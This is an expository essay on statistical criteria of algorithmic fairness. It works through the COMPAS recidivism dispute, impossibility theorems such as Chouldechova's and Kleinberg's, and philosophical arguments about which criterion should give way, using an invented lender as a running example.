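A causal model can also make the criterion very strict. Suppose prejudiced employers keep members of group B out of steady jobs, and people without steady jobs default more often. The lender then generally cannot rely on employment, or even on a perfect forecast of repayment, because group membership affects both. This is deliberate, to stop past injustice from determining who gets a loan. But *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification* (2020) gives a case where the result seems wrong. A severe visual impairment is a protected disability that makes a person worse at driving,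 and it seems fair for an insurer to consider driving ability. Kusner and colleagues mention variants that exempt some causal paths, though someone must then decide which paths are acceptable.

If the lender uses only information that group membership does not influence, its approval rates will usually be equal across groups. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) argues that the two criteria are basically the same. To the extent that this is true, the objections to demographic parity also apply to counterfactual fairness.

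A deeper dispute concerns what it means to change someone's race. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, consider the claim that a university would have admitted Nora if she had not been Latina. To assess this claim, a modeller has to change Nora's race and keep much else about her the same. They argue that this makes sense only if race is a biological trait, a view they consider scientifically outdated. If race is partly a matter of history and power, it is unclear which facts about Nora would stay the same.

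Kusner and colleagues anticipated this objection. They treat "changing race" as shorthand for many more specific changes, some of which researchers can make, for example by randomising the names on job applications. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that people do not agree on what perceived race is either. The name experiments show whether an employer reacts to a name, but they cannot show what grades Nora would have had if her life had been different, and counterfactual fairness often depends on that.

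### Why leaving out the protected attribute is not enough

A simpler proposal, known as "fairness through unawareness", is to delete race or sex from the data. The lender already ignores group membership and still fails three of the five group criteria because the groups have different scores.

In real data, other features also stand in for the missing one, as a postcode can for race, so deleting one field from a detailed profile removes very little information. Dwork and colleagues cite an informal study that predicted whether men were gay from the sexual preferences of their male friends on Facebook. They also describe an advertising network that used web visitors' browsing, location and shopping to sort them into 66 groups, which the bank Capital One used to decide which credit cards to show them.

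A system can even be unfair because it doesn't know a protected attribute. If car colour reflects both how aggressively people drive and racial differences in taste, an insurer that knows only the colour overcharges one racial group. Knowing each driver's race would let it correct for the difference in taste and set prices by aggressiveness.

Deleting the stand-ins for group membership as well is not a full solution, because some of them matter in their own right. Hardt and colleagues compare two imaginary cases. In one, a lender's score combines financial activity with the language spoken at home, which predicts repayment only because it reveals the applicant's group. In the other, the score is simply income, which affects repayment directly and differs between groups. They choose the numbers so that scores, outcomes and group membership follow exactly the same pattern in both cases. The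 two cases therefore have the same result under all five group criteria, although the first looks much more like racial profiling.

Equal approval rates can also hide unequal treatment. Ferrara describes a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so that the two biases cancel out. To detect this, an auditor can calculate how much each feature contributed to each decision and train a second model to predict the person's group from those contributions. If its predictions are better than chance, the first model treats the groups differently, even when it approves them at equal rates.

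### How certain is a measured gap?

The lender's rates have been exact so far, but in practice an auditor estimates them from a sample, and some are harder to estimate than others. Demographic parity needs only decisions and group labels. Predictive parity also needs the repayment records of approved borrowers. Equalised odds and equal opportunity also depend on whether refused applicants would have repaid, and those applicants have no repayment records.

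Suppose the auditor does have all this information for the lender's 200 applicants. An approximate 95% confidence interval for a gap between two rates p<sub>A</sub> and p<sub>B</sub>, measured on n<sub>A</sub> and n<sub>B</sub> people, is

(p<sub>A</sub> − p<sub>B</sub>) ± 1.96 × √[p<sub>A</sub>(1 − p<sub>A</sub>)/n<sub>A</sub> + p<sub>B</sub>(1 − p<sub>B</sub>)/n<sub>B</sub>].

This gives a range of about 17 to 43 points for the 30-point gap in approval rates. The equal opportunity gap is also 30 points, but it is based on only 50 people in one group and 32 in the other, so its range is wider, at 9 to 51 points. With ten applicants in each group and the same approval rates, the range would be roughly −10 to 70 points, which is compatible with no gap.

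Many audits flag any gap above a fixed threshold, regardless of group size. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) tested a 10-point threshold on the COMPAS data and on American census data. The threshold flagged gaps in small groups that could easily have been noise, and missed well-supported gaps in large ones. For one small COMPAS group, the result depended on how the researchers had randomly split the data.

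One proposed statistical test adapts to group size and can show when a group is too small for it to detect a disadvantage. If a system refuses 30% of people overall, the test detects a disadvantage in a group of ten only if at least six members are refused. If the system refuses half, the threshold rises to nine. If it refuses 90%, the test can't detect a disadvantage in a group of fewer than 35, even if every member is refused.

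Small groups are hard to avoid because people belong to several groups at once. Suppose a lender approves 40 of 50 men and 10 of 50 women in group A, and 10 of 50 men and 40 of 50 women in group B. It approves half of each group and half of each sex, but only a fifth of the women in A. An auditor has to check combinations of groups to find this disparity, and the six racial categories, three age bands and two sexes in the COMPAS data make 36 combinations.

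The 78 patient subgroups in *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of clinical risk models, had a median of only 308 members, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30. In simulations with 500 people per group, a test detected a true five-point gap in equalised odds only 9% of the time. With 8,000 per group, it detected the gap 73% of the time, but none of the subgroups was that large. Running many tests also produces false alarms. At the usual 5% significance level, an auditor who tested 78 subgroups with no real gaps would expect to flag about four of them.

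One response is to give small groups less weight. Kearns and colleagues multiply each group's gap by its share of the population, so a 50-point gap for 1% of people counts the same as a one-point gap for 50% of people. Ferrara and colleagues note that this can leave a small group unprotected even when it is treated very unequally.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) instead counts only the part of a gap that chance cannot explain, measured from zero to the nearer end of the confidence interval. For the lender's approval rates, that part is about 17 points, but in the version with ten applicants per group it is zero. The paper also presents a training method that puts little weight on gaps that could be noise, so that a model does not lose accuracy correcting differences that may not exist. In tests with many small groups, the method gave a better balance of fairness and accuracy than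 earlier methods. But a result of zero may only mean that the group is small. Real discrimination against 30 people could go undetected indefinitely, so this approach also offers the smallest groups little protection.

An auditor who finds an uncertain gap can correct it, ignore it, collect more data or keep monitoring it, according to Fan and Wang (2026) in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* Their rule for choosing is based on the gap's size, how precisely it was measured, the group's size and how serious a mistake would be. In simulations, the rule reduced the average loss from wrong decisions by 19.2% compared with acting on the gap's size alone. For the lender, though, collecting more data on equal opportunity would mean approving low scorers at random, which would be harmful.

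## Why can the criteria not all be met at once?

The best-known conflict between fairness criteria concerns COMPAS, an American score for the risk of reoffending. In 2016, ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 and matched them with later criminal records. Scores run from 1 to 10, and the developer, Northpointe, labels 1 to 4 as low risk. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats any score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending and counts people as reoffenders if police booked them into jail for a new offence within two years.

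| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |

Unlike a loan approval, a positive prediction here is bad for the person. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% of white defendants (349 of 1,488) had a higher-risk label. Among those who reoffended, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had a low-risk label. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

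Northpointe replied that COMPAS met predictive parity, meaning that a higher-risk label was about equally reliable for Black and white defendants. ProPublica's own counts support this, since 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants with that label reoffended. Chouldechova found that the scores were also approximately calibrated.

Both sets of figures were right because the two sides divided the number of wrong higher-risk labels by different totals. The 805 Black defendants who were wrongly labelled made up 45% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, but 37% of the Black defendants with a higher-risk label. For the 349 white defendants who were wrongly labelled, the shares were 23% and 41%. A higher-risk label was therefore slightly more likely to be wrong for a white defendant, but among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were about twice as likely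 as white defendants to get one.

Raising ProPublica's cut-off, which some critics thought was too low, does not remove the gap between Black and white defendants. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated high risk.

The gap matters wherever the label leads to harsher treatment. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives low-risk defendants a short sentence and the rest a long one. If the label added 12 months, the 21-point gap in false positive rates would mean that, among defendants who would not reoffend, Black defendants served about 2.6 months longer on average than white defendants.

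ProPublica's reporters checked 400 random cases and found that 3.75% had errors in matching scores to criminal records. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reports an important problem with the two-year follow-up data. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but the conflict between the criteria does not depend on their exact values.

### The arithmetic behind the dispute

Chouldechova derived an equation that links the two sides' figures. It uses the rate that predictive parity compares, the share of positive predictions that turn out to be right, known as the positive predictive value (PPV). The equation also uses the true positive rate (TPR), the false positive rate (FPR) and the base rate p. For a group of N people, the derivation has three steps:

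1. The group contains pN people who have the outcome, and the system correctly identifies TPR × pN of them.
2. For every correct positive prediction, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. If the PPV is 80%, for example, there is one wrong prediction for every four correct ones.
3. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by (1 − p)N, the number of people without the outcome, gives the false positive rate.

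The result is

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR, the last two factors are the same for both groups. The first factor depends only on the base rate, so groups with different base rates must have different false positive rates. The only exception is a system with no false positives, where both sides of the equation are zero.

In the COMPAS data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

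| | p/(1 − p) | (1 − PPV)/PPV | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 1.06 | 0.59 | 72% | 45% |
| White defendants | 0.65 | 0.69 | 52% | 23% |

If the PPV and TPR for white defendants had been the same as for Black defendants, their false positive rate would have been about 27%, still far below the 45% for Black defendants. The equation makes some imbalance unavoidable, but it does not determine the size of the gap. The gap ProPublica found was wider partly because COMPAS identified a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders. A score with equal PPVs could also have had equal false positive rates, but only by identifying white reoffenders about 1.6 times as often as Black reoffenders.

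These base rates count arrests, which may reflect uneven policing, but the equation holds for whatever outcome the score predicts.

The invented lender faces the same conflict. It could meet equalised odds by using a lottery to approve about 68% of the high scorers in group A. In group B, it would approve all the high scorers and use a lottery to approve about 8% of the low scorers. In both groups, about 54% of people who would repay and 14% of people who would default would then get a loan. But 80% of the borrowers in A would repay, compared with 65% in B, so the lender would no longer meet predictive parity.

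### The same conflict for scores

Chouldechova's equation is about yes-or-no decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. They showed that calibration within groups and equal average scores for people with the same outcome are compatible in only two cases:

- **Equal base rates.** The lender could then give everyone the shared base rate as their score, although this would be no help in choosing between applicants.
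- **Perfect prediction.** Everyone who would repay scores 1 and everyone who would default scores 0.

Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, give a short proof. When a score is calibrated, each group's average score equals its base rate. Suppose that in both groups the average is m<sub>1</sub> among people who would repay and m<sub>0</sub> among people who would default. Then each group satisfies

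p = p × m<sub>1</sub> + (1 − p) × m<sub>0</sub>.

Subtracting group B's equation from group A's gives

p<sub>A</sub> − p<sub>B</sub> = (p<sub>A</sub> − p<sub>B</sub>)(m<sub>1</sub> − m<sub>0</sub>).

If the base rates differ, m<sub>1</sub> − m<sub>0</sub> must equal 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so this is possible only if m<sub>1</sub> is 1 and m<sub>0</sub> is 0, which is perfect prediction.

In the lender's group A, the two averages are 0.68 and 0.32. If the lender gave group B the same averages, the average score in B would be about 0.44, which is too high because only 32% of its members would repay.

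The theorem applies to any method of assigning scores, including human judgement. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score that comes close to calibration and equal averages must come close to one of the two special cases.

Demographic parity causes similar conflicts. Smola and Smola show that when base rates differ, no calibrated score can have the same distribution in both groups, because the averages would have to differ. A score with the same distribution in both groups and equal error rates at every cut-off would carry no information about the outcome. Researchers studying educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s had already found that their definitions of fairness could not all be met at once.

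A single yes-or-no decision is slightly less constrained. The lender could approve all 20 high scorers in B and choose 20 of the 50 high scorers in A by lottery. It would then approve 20% of each group, and 80% of those approved in each group would repay, so it would meet both demographic parity and predictive parity. But it would approve only 32% of the people in A who would repay, compared with 50% in B.

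Even when base rates are equal, Smola and Smola prove that meeting a finite list of criteria can never certify that a system is fair. Each criterion checks one kind of difference between the groups. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0.5, while half of the other group scores 0.3 and half scores 0.7. Both groups average 0.5, so an auditor who compares only averages will miss the difference in how widely the scores vary. However many checks the auditor adds, the groups' data can still differ in some way that none of them covers. This standard is demanding because it counts any difference between the groups' data as a possible violation, including differences that nobody would object to. Smola and Smola also show that, under fairly mild assumptions, the largest difference that could go undetected shrinks as an auditor adds well-chosen criteria.

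### An unfairness budget

Since the criteria conflict, a provider needs to know how much of each kind of unfairness it has to accept. Elzayn and Goldin (2026) answer this in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* for any globally calibrated score. With such a score, applicants who score 0.8 have an 80% chance of repayment overall, though not necessarily within each group.

Their identity uses two kinds of gap between the groups, here always B minus A. The imbalance I(y) is the gap in average scores among people with the same outcome, where y is 1 for people who would repay and 0 for people who would default. The miscalibration C(z) is the gap in repayment rates among people with the same score z. The identity is

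w(1) × I(1) + w(0) × I(0) + Σ<sub>z</sub> w(z) × C(z) = MSE × [P(B | Y = 1) − P(B | Y = 0)].

The mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome. The bracket compares B's share of the people who would repay with its share of the people who would default. Elzayn and Goldin call the whole right-hand side the "total unfairness budget".

Each weight w is the share of all applicants who have that outcome or score, multiplied by group A's share of those people and by group B's share. A gap therefore counts for more when it affects many people and both groups are well represented among them. If everyone with a certain score belonged to one group, that score's weight would be zero.

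For the lender, the left-hand side works out as follows.

| Source of unfairness | Gap, B minus A | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of people who would repay | 0.50 − 0.68 = −0.18 | 0.41 × 0.61 × 0.39 = 0.098 | −0.0176 |
| Scores of people who would default | 0.235 − 0.32 = −0.085 | 0.59 × 0.42 × 0.58 = 0.144 | −0.0122 |
| Miscalibration at 0.8 | 0 | 0.071 | 0 |
| Miscalibration at 0.2 | 0 | 0.154 | 0 |
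| Total | | | −0.0298 |

The right-hand side gives the same total. Of the people who score 0.8, four in five repay, with a squared error of 0.04, and one in five defaults, with a squared error of 0.64. The average squared error is 0.16, as it is for people who score 0.2. Group B makes up 39.0% of the people who would repay and 57.6% of those who would default, a difference of −0.186. Multiplying 0.16 by −0.186 gives −0.0298. The minus sign means people in B get lower scores than people in A with the same outcome.

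Elzayn and Goldin's proof starts with the covariance between group and outcome, a measure of how the two vary together. Comparing people with the same score separates out the miscalibration, and comparing people with the same outcome then separates out the imbalance. For a yes-or-no outcome, the remainder simplifies to the budget.

The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues follows directly from this identity. If every gap is zero, the budget must be zero, so either the score makes no errors or the groups have equal base rates. The identity also applies when some gaps are not zero. If the lender keeps its current accuracy, it can reduce one kind of unfairness only by increasing another. If better data halved its mean squared error, the budget would also halve.

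Elzayn and Goldin's conclusion that accuracy and fairness go together in predictions of this kind is true only of the net total, in which gaps in opposite directions cancel out. If a score were too low for people in B who would repay and too high for those who would default, the total could still be close to zero. A more accurate model could therefore have a smaller budget but a larger gap for one of these groups.

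They tested the identity on COMPAS and three other standard datasets, which cover American incomes, German credit applications and a Portuguese bank's marketing. When they gave their models more information, accuracy improved and total unfairness fell, as the identity predicts. They then tried common fairness methods from the software libraries Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. Methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another. These methods also tended to reduce accuracy, which increased total unfairness.

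In another test, Elzayn and Goldin added a penalty for imbalance when they trained a model. Increasing the penalty reduced imbalance but raised miscalibration and the total. When they penalised only the imbalance among people who had the outcome, the imbalance among everyone else also improved in some datasets, but in COMPAS it changed so much that it reversed direction. Such methods can still be useful to a provider that considers one kind of unfairness worse than another.

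### Accepting small gaps

The impossibility results are about exact equality, which few organisations need. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) examined what happens if false positive rates, false negative rates and PPVs may differ slightly between groups. Counting in steps of one percentage point, it found 3,640 arithmetically possible combinations of these rates with no tolerance and 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points. A tolerance of 5 points was generally enough to meet all three criteria when base rates differed by up to 10 points, and sometimes when they differed by 20. The criteria were easier to meet together when base rates were near 50%.

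They also tested 32 combinations of a prediction task and a sensitive attribute, such as sex, from five real datasets. For each combination, they searched for a set of people whose selection would approximately meet all three criteria. They found one in all but three cases. One of the failures was for a German-language exam in Ukraine, where the base rates for rural and urban students differed by 18 percentage points and the overall base rate was only 11%. For a task about travel times in New York, the gap between racial groups was larger, at 21 points, but base rates were closer to 50%, and a solution existed when the system selected between 5% and 55% of people.

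These searches used the true outcomes, which a real system does not know when it makes a decision. They show that a fair selection exists, but a provider may have no way to find it.

Chouldechova's equation allows combinations of rates that the lender cannot achieve with the scores it has. Suppose the lender's PPV were 80% in group A and 75% in group B, and it approved 60% of the people in A who would repay and 65% of those in B. By the equation, its false positive rates would be 15% in A and about 10% in B, so every gap would be within 5 points. But to approve 65% of the people in B who would repay, the lender would have to lend to 30% of the low scorers. It would then also approve 34% of the people in B who would default, rather than about 10%.

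A fixed tolerance can also hide large relative differences. False positive rates of 1% and 5% are only 4 percentage points apart, but people in one group are five times as likely to experience the error.

### Separating the score from the decision

A provider can also apply one criterion to the score and another to the decision. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) work out when a calibrated score can lead to equal error rates at a particular cut-off shared by both groups.

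After the lottery, for example, the lender could replace each person's score with the repayment rate among applicants in their group who received the same decision. The new scores would be 0.80 for approved applicants and 0.35 for refused ones in group A, and 0.65 and 0.20 in group B. These scores are calibrated within each group, and applying a cut-off of one half to them would reproduce the lottery's decisions, with equal error rates.

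The method works only for some cut-offs. At its own cut-off of one third, the lender would want to lend to the refused applicants in A, since 35% of them would repay, and no other calibrated scores would solve this problem. At a cut-off of two thirds, the lender would want to refuse the approved applicants in B. Other calibrated scores would solve that problem only if they were so low that nobody got a loan, for example if each applicant's score were their group's base rate. More informative data would widen the range of cut-offs that work.

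The method also makes the scores less informative. About 16 of the 50 high scorers in A lose the lottery and get a score of 0.35, although four in five of them would repay. The lender's mean squared error rises from 0.16 to 0.19, so its unfairness budget grows by about a fifth. The PPVs are still unequal, and people who would repay still have a higher average score in A (0.59) than in B (0.44). Reich and Vijaykumar acknowledge that conflicts with other criteria remain.

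Their method removed the gaps in COMPAS's error rates while keeping its scores calibrated. They also used it on an American household survey with more than 1,800 variables to predict whether people would be able to pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills. For this task, they required only equal true positive rates between people with more and less education.

| Method | TPR, more education | TPR, less education | Lender's loss |
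|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate model | 79.5% | 66.1% | 0.517 |
| Calibrated scores with equal TPRs | 72.7% | 72.7% | 0.532 |
| Model without sensitive variables | 60.3% | 51.8% | 0.591 |

Requiring equal true positive rates cost the lender a little and made reliable applicants with more education less likely to get a loan. But leaving out the sensitive variables was worse for the lender and for reliable applicants in both groups.

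### Outcomes that vary or respond

The conflict can also disappear when the outcome has more than two possible values. Suppose a lender predicts what share of a loan each person will repay, and these shares are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The lender knows only whether someone will repay more than half, so it predicts 0.75 for those who will and 0.25 for everyone else. Group A makes up 90% of the people in the upper half and 10% of those in the lower half, but within each half, repayment does not depend on group.

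This example, adapted from Elzayn and Goldin, satisfies both calibration and balance, even though the predictions are imperfect and the average share repaid is 70% in A and 30% in B. It is calibrated because people with the same prediction repay the same amount on average in both groups, and balanced because people who repay the same amount always get the same prediction.

The example depends on a convenient pattern. Elzayn and Goldin prove that the conflict returns if a group's share of people rises or falls steadily with the outcome and predictions never exaggerate differences in outcomes. The example's predictions do exaggerate them, jumping from 0.25 to 0.75 between people who repay just under half and those who repay just over half. The conflict also returns if the lender counts only people who repay at least 90% as good borrowers, because the outcome is then yes or no again, with base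 rates of 18% in A and 2% in B.

All of these results take people's behaviour as fixed. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, consider systems that people respond to, such as a tax authority that uses an algorithm to choose whom to audit. In their model, a person complies with the rules if the cost of doing so is no more than

r × (TPR − FPR),

where r is the value of a favourable decision to that person's group, which they call the stakes. The authority first equalises the error rates. It then adjusts the stakes for each group until both groups comply at the same rate. With equal base rates, predictive parity follows.

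Suppose compliance costs have the same spread in both groups but are one unit higher on average in group B. If the true positive rate is 70% and the false positive rate is 20%, the stakes for B must be two units higher than for A. The same decision then has different consequences for the two groups, which is another form of unequal treatment. Fines that rise with income already vary the consequences in a similar way.

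Penn and Patty prove that unequal stakes are unavoidable if one group's compliance costs are consistently higher. In other cases, equal stakes can be achieved, but sometimes only by discouraging people from complying. This analysis does not help when incentives cannot change the outcome, as with a medical diagnosis.

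## Which criterion should give way?

When base rates differ, a lender or a court has to give up at least one of the criteria. This is a moral dilemma only if fairness requires all of them, and Hedden (2021) argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that it does not. He examines eleven criteria and concludes that only calibration within groups might be required.

### Hedden's coins

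Hedden looks for a prediction method that is obviously fair and checks which criteria it fails. In his example, people receive weighted coins at random, each labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then go at random into one of two rooms. The best possible way to predict whose coin will land heads is to use the label as the person's score and predict heads if it is above 0.5. This method ignores which room the person is in.

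Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. Suppose the coins with each label land heads at exactly the labelled rate.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Get heads, of everyone (base rate) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Predicted heads, of everyone | 12 of 20 (60%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
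| Predicted heads, of those who get heads | 9 of 10 (90%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Predicted heads, of those who get tails | 3 of 10 (30%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Get heads, of those predicted heads | 9 of 12 (75%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |

The method fails demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalised odds and predictive parity, even though the base rates are equal. It makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there have a probability of heads close to 0.5, which makes them hard to predict, but nobody has wronged the people in that room. Hedden concludes that failing these criteria may be evidence of unfairness but is not unfair in itself.

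The method does meet the calibration criterion. Hedden supports calibration for much the same reason as Kleinberg and colleagues, and adds that miscalibration seems to amount to treating people differently because of their group.

He doubts that calibration is enough for fairness. Calibrated scores can shut out a whole group. The lender's scores would do this if it scored everyone by their group's base rate. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) point out in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that a bank could have much the same effect by scoring applicants only by postcode, a strategy close to redlining.

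Calibration can also require a provider to use a protected attribute. COMPAS scores do not account for sex, and Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women in Broward County with a score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5. A court that treats men and women with the same score alike is therefore too harsh on women. Hedden would rather give up blindness to group membership than calibration.

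### Are people like coins?

In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a reply to Hedden arguing that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. Hedden's example differs from real predictions because a coin's label describes that coin, whereas a credit score describes how other people with similar files behaved. Race can also affect a person's schooling, income and treatment by the police, while a room has no effect on the coins in it.

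Hedden accepts that his example is unrealistic, but says that one fair case that fails a criterion shows that fairness does not always require that criterion. He also gives a version with real people, in which borrowers with calibrated scores are assigned to rooms at random. However unjust the borrowers' circumstances, the scores can fail the same criteria without being unfair to anyone on the basis of their room.

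This is a good answer to anyone who thinks error rates must be equal between any two groups. It is weaker against a narrower view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* attributes to Lazar and Stone the claim that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and the provider could improve that accuracy without unreasonably compromising predictions for others. Their reasons depend on the group's history, and a group formed by assigning people to a room at random has no such history. Hedden would need to show that a principle of fairness must hold for every conceivable group. Many moral duties apply only in certain circumstances. A duty to make amends, for example, exists only where someone has done wrong.

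According to Hu, another philosopher the encyclopedia discusses, a score that isn't perfectly accurate will always be miscalibrated for some groups. The lender's scores are calibrated for groups A and B, but perhaps 90% of nurses with a score of 0.8 would repay and only 70% of waiters. Somebody therefore has to decide which groups the scores should be calibrated for, and that decision depends on social as well as statistical considerations.

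Other philosophers have proposed new criteria, such as Eva's "base rate tracking", which requires each group's average score to mirror its base rate. The lender passes, with averages of 0.50 and 0.32. But it would still pass if it gave 0.2 to everyone in group A who now has 0.8, and vice versa, so this criterion can't be enough by itself.

Beigang compares only people who are alike in everything except group membership. If we match applicants by score, the lender passes again, because it treats any two people with the same score alike. But matching by score leaves out of the comparison the difference in scores that people in group B may object to.

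### Who bears the cost of mistakes?

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, defends a version of the error-rate approach. She argues that predictive parity is mainly about what to believe about a person, whereas fairness is usually about how to treat them. Suppose a juror is 75% sure that John punched Bill. The juror should acquit John in a criminal trial but find him liable if Bill sues for damages. The belief is the same in both cases, but a wrongful conviction is much worse than a wrongful award of damages.

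Hellman therefore compares how a system balances the two kinds of mistake for each group, by dividing the false positive rate by the false negative rate. She calls it "error ratio parity" when this ratio is equal across groups. Airport security accepts many false positives because missing a terrorist could be deadly, while criminal courts accept more false negatives to avoid convicting innocent people. She worries that a system might treat one group like airline passengers and another like defendants. In ProPublica's COMPAS data, the ratio was about 1.6 for Black defendants (45% to 28%) and 0.5 for white defendants (23% to 48%).

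The harm a mistake does also depends on what happens next and to whom. Mayson and Grant point out that if a high-risk score led to helpful services instead of jail, extra false positives among Black defendants would not seem unfair to them. The encyclopedia also describes Long's proposal to use different thresholds when the same mistake harms one group more. Unnecessarily high bail, for example, does more harm to someone with little money.

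### The objection from group make-up

Error rates depend on who is in a group as well as how the system treats them. The invented lender uses one cut-off for everybody and gives each kind of mistake the same weight in both groups. Yet its error ratio is 1 in group A (20% to 20%) and about 0.12 in group B (5.9% to 50%), because B has fewer high scorers. Someone who saw only these ratios might think the lender was far more worried about bad loans in B.

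Corbett-Davies and Goel call this the problem of infra-marginality. A double standard would show up among people near the cut-off, but error rates also count everyone far from it. They imagine prosecutors who start charging more Black people with minor drug offences. Suppose a court detains 400 of the 1,000 Black defendants who would not commit a violent crime, a false positive rate of 40%. If prosecutors then charge another 600 low-risk Black people and the court releases them all, the rate falls to 25%. The measure improves even though the new policy has arguably hurt Black people and the court has not changed how it treats anyone.

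They also estimated the risk of violent reoffending in the Broward County data, where police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. The predictions were about equally good for both groups, but at a detention threshold of 25%, the false positive rate was higher for Black defendants. The two rates matched only when the researchers made the predictions for Black defendants barely better than chance. This result undermines Hardt and colleagues' hope that equalising error rates would encourage better data collection.

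A court could instead keep the accurate predictions and set the threshold at 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. If 25% was the right balance between preventing crime and avoiding detention, the court would wrongly detain some white defendants and wrongly release some Black defendants. Those releases would put potential victims at greater risk, and the victims often come from the same community as the defendant. In a later version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) conclude that formal criteria typically lead to policies that are worse on every goal than an available alternative.

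Hellman accepts the point about group make-up, so she treats unequal error ratios as a warning sign, not proof, of unfairness. In her view, they give a provider extra reason to check its data and to ask whether past injustice caused the difference in base rates. Hedden similarly allows that unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness.

The objection seems decisive against a general rule that error rates must be equal. However, its claim that everyone faces the same standard depends on accurate risk estimates. If police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same behaviour, a score based on arrests overstates their risk, so a single threshold holds them to a stricter standard. Corbett-Davies and Goel recognise this problem and note that arrests for violent crime are thought to be less distorted than arrests for minor offences.

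### Are the measured differences real?

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian argue in *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016) that the choice of criterion depends on assumptions about the data. They distinguish the quality a decision maker cares about, such as reliability, from the measurements that stand in for it. Someone who thinks the measurements broadly reflect that quality has reason to treat people with similar measurements alike. Someone who thinks the groups basically don't differ in that quality will see a measured gap between them as a distortion, and so has reason to prefer demographic parity. The measurements alone can't show who is right, because nobody observes the quality directly.

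The idea that the groups are the same underneath can mean two things, which call for different remedies. One is that the gap is an error in the records. Suppose the lender records a default in group B as soon as a payment is late, but gives group A an extra month. If 18 of B's 68 recorded defaulters would in fact repay, the true base rate is 50% in both groups. The scores for B are then too low, and correcting the records would help both the lender and its applicants.

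Alternatively, the records may be accurate but reflect an unjust history, for example if employers have kept people in group B out of steady jobs. Approving more low scorers would then lead to more real defaults, and somebody would have to bear the cost. Hellman argues that there is still a moral reason not to "compound" an injustice by using its effects against the victim. Her example is a parole board that keeps a prisoner in jail because he was abused as a child, which makes him more likely to reoffend. The prediction may be accurate, but the board is using a wrong done to him as a reason to harm him further. Hellman thinks other reasons can outweigh this one, such as the safety of potential victims.

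### What theories of justice recommend

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose that people who are alike in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have the same prospects, whatever their race or sex. This principle connects several criteria, because what it requires depends on which features count. If no feature justifies giving a loan to one applicant and not another, it requires demographic parity. If the relevant feature is whether a person would repay, it requires equalised odds. If the relevant feature is the best available estimate of repayment, the lender already complies with the principle.

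Theories of distributive justice give different answers, and some do not lead to equality between groups at all.

| Theory | Central idea | Possible rule for the lender | Current result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | Everyone has an equal claim | Demographic parity | Fails, at 50% and 20% |
| Desert | People who would repay deserve a loan | Equal opportunity | Fails, at 80% and 50% |
| Sufficiency | Everyone should have enough | Approve at least half of those who would repay in each group | Passes, at 80% and 50% |
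| Priority to the worst off | A benefit matters more if the recipient is worse off | Accept lower scores from poorer applicants if the loans help them | Depends on the effects of the loans |

These pairings are debatable. A supporter of desert might reward effort instead of repayment, since an illness can make a careful borrower default. The minimum of one half is only an illustration, and the theory of sufficiency does not define how much is enough.

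Priority to the worst off depends most on the facts. Suppose a borrower gains 1 by repaying a loan and loses 0.5 by defaulting. A low scorer then loses 0.2 on average (0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.5), so lending to low scorers in group B would hurt the people it was meant to help. If a borrower lost only 0.1 by defaulting, a low scorer would gain 0.12 on average, and priority to the worst off would favour the loan unless the lender's losses mattered more.

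Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, also connects fairness criteria with philosophical theories and argues that choosing a criterion means judging which inequalities are acceptable in a particular context. He uses "sufficiency" to mean equal predictive values across groups, which is unrelated to the theory in the table. One context he studies is insurance pricing, where the case for calibration is particularly strong.

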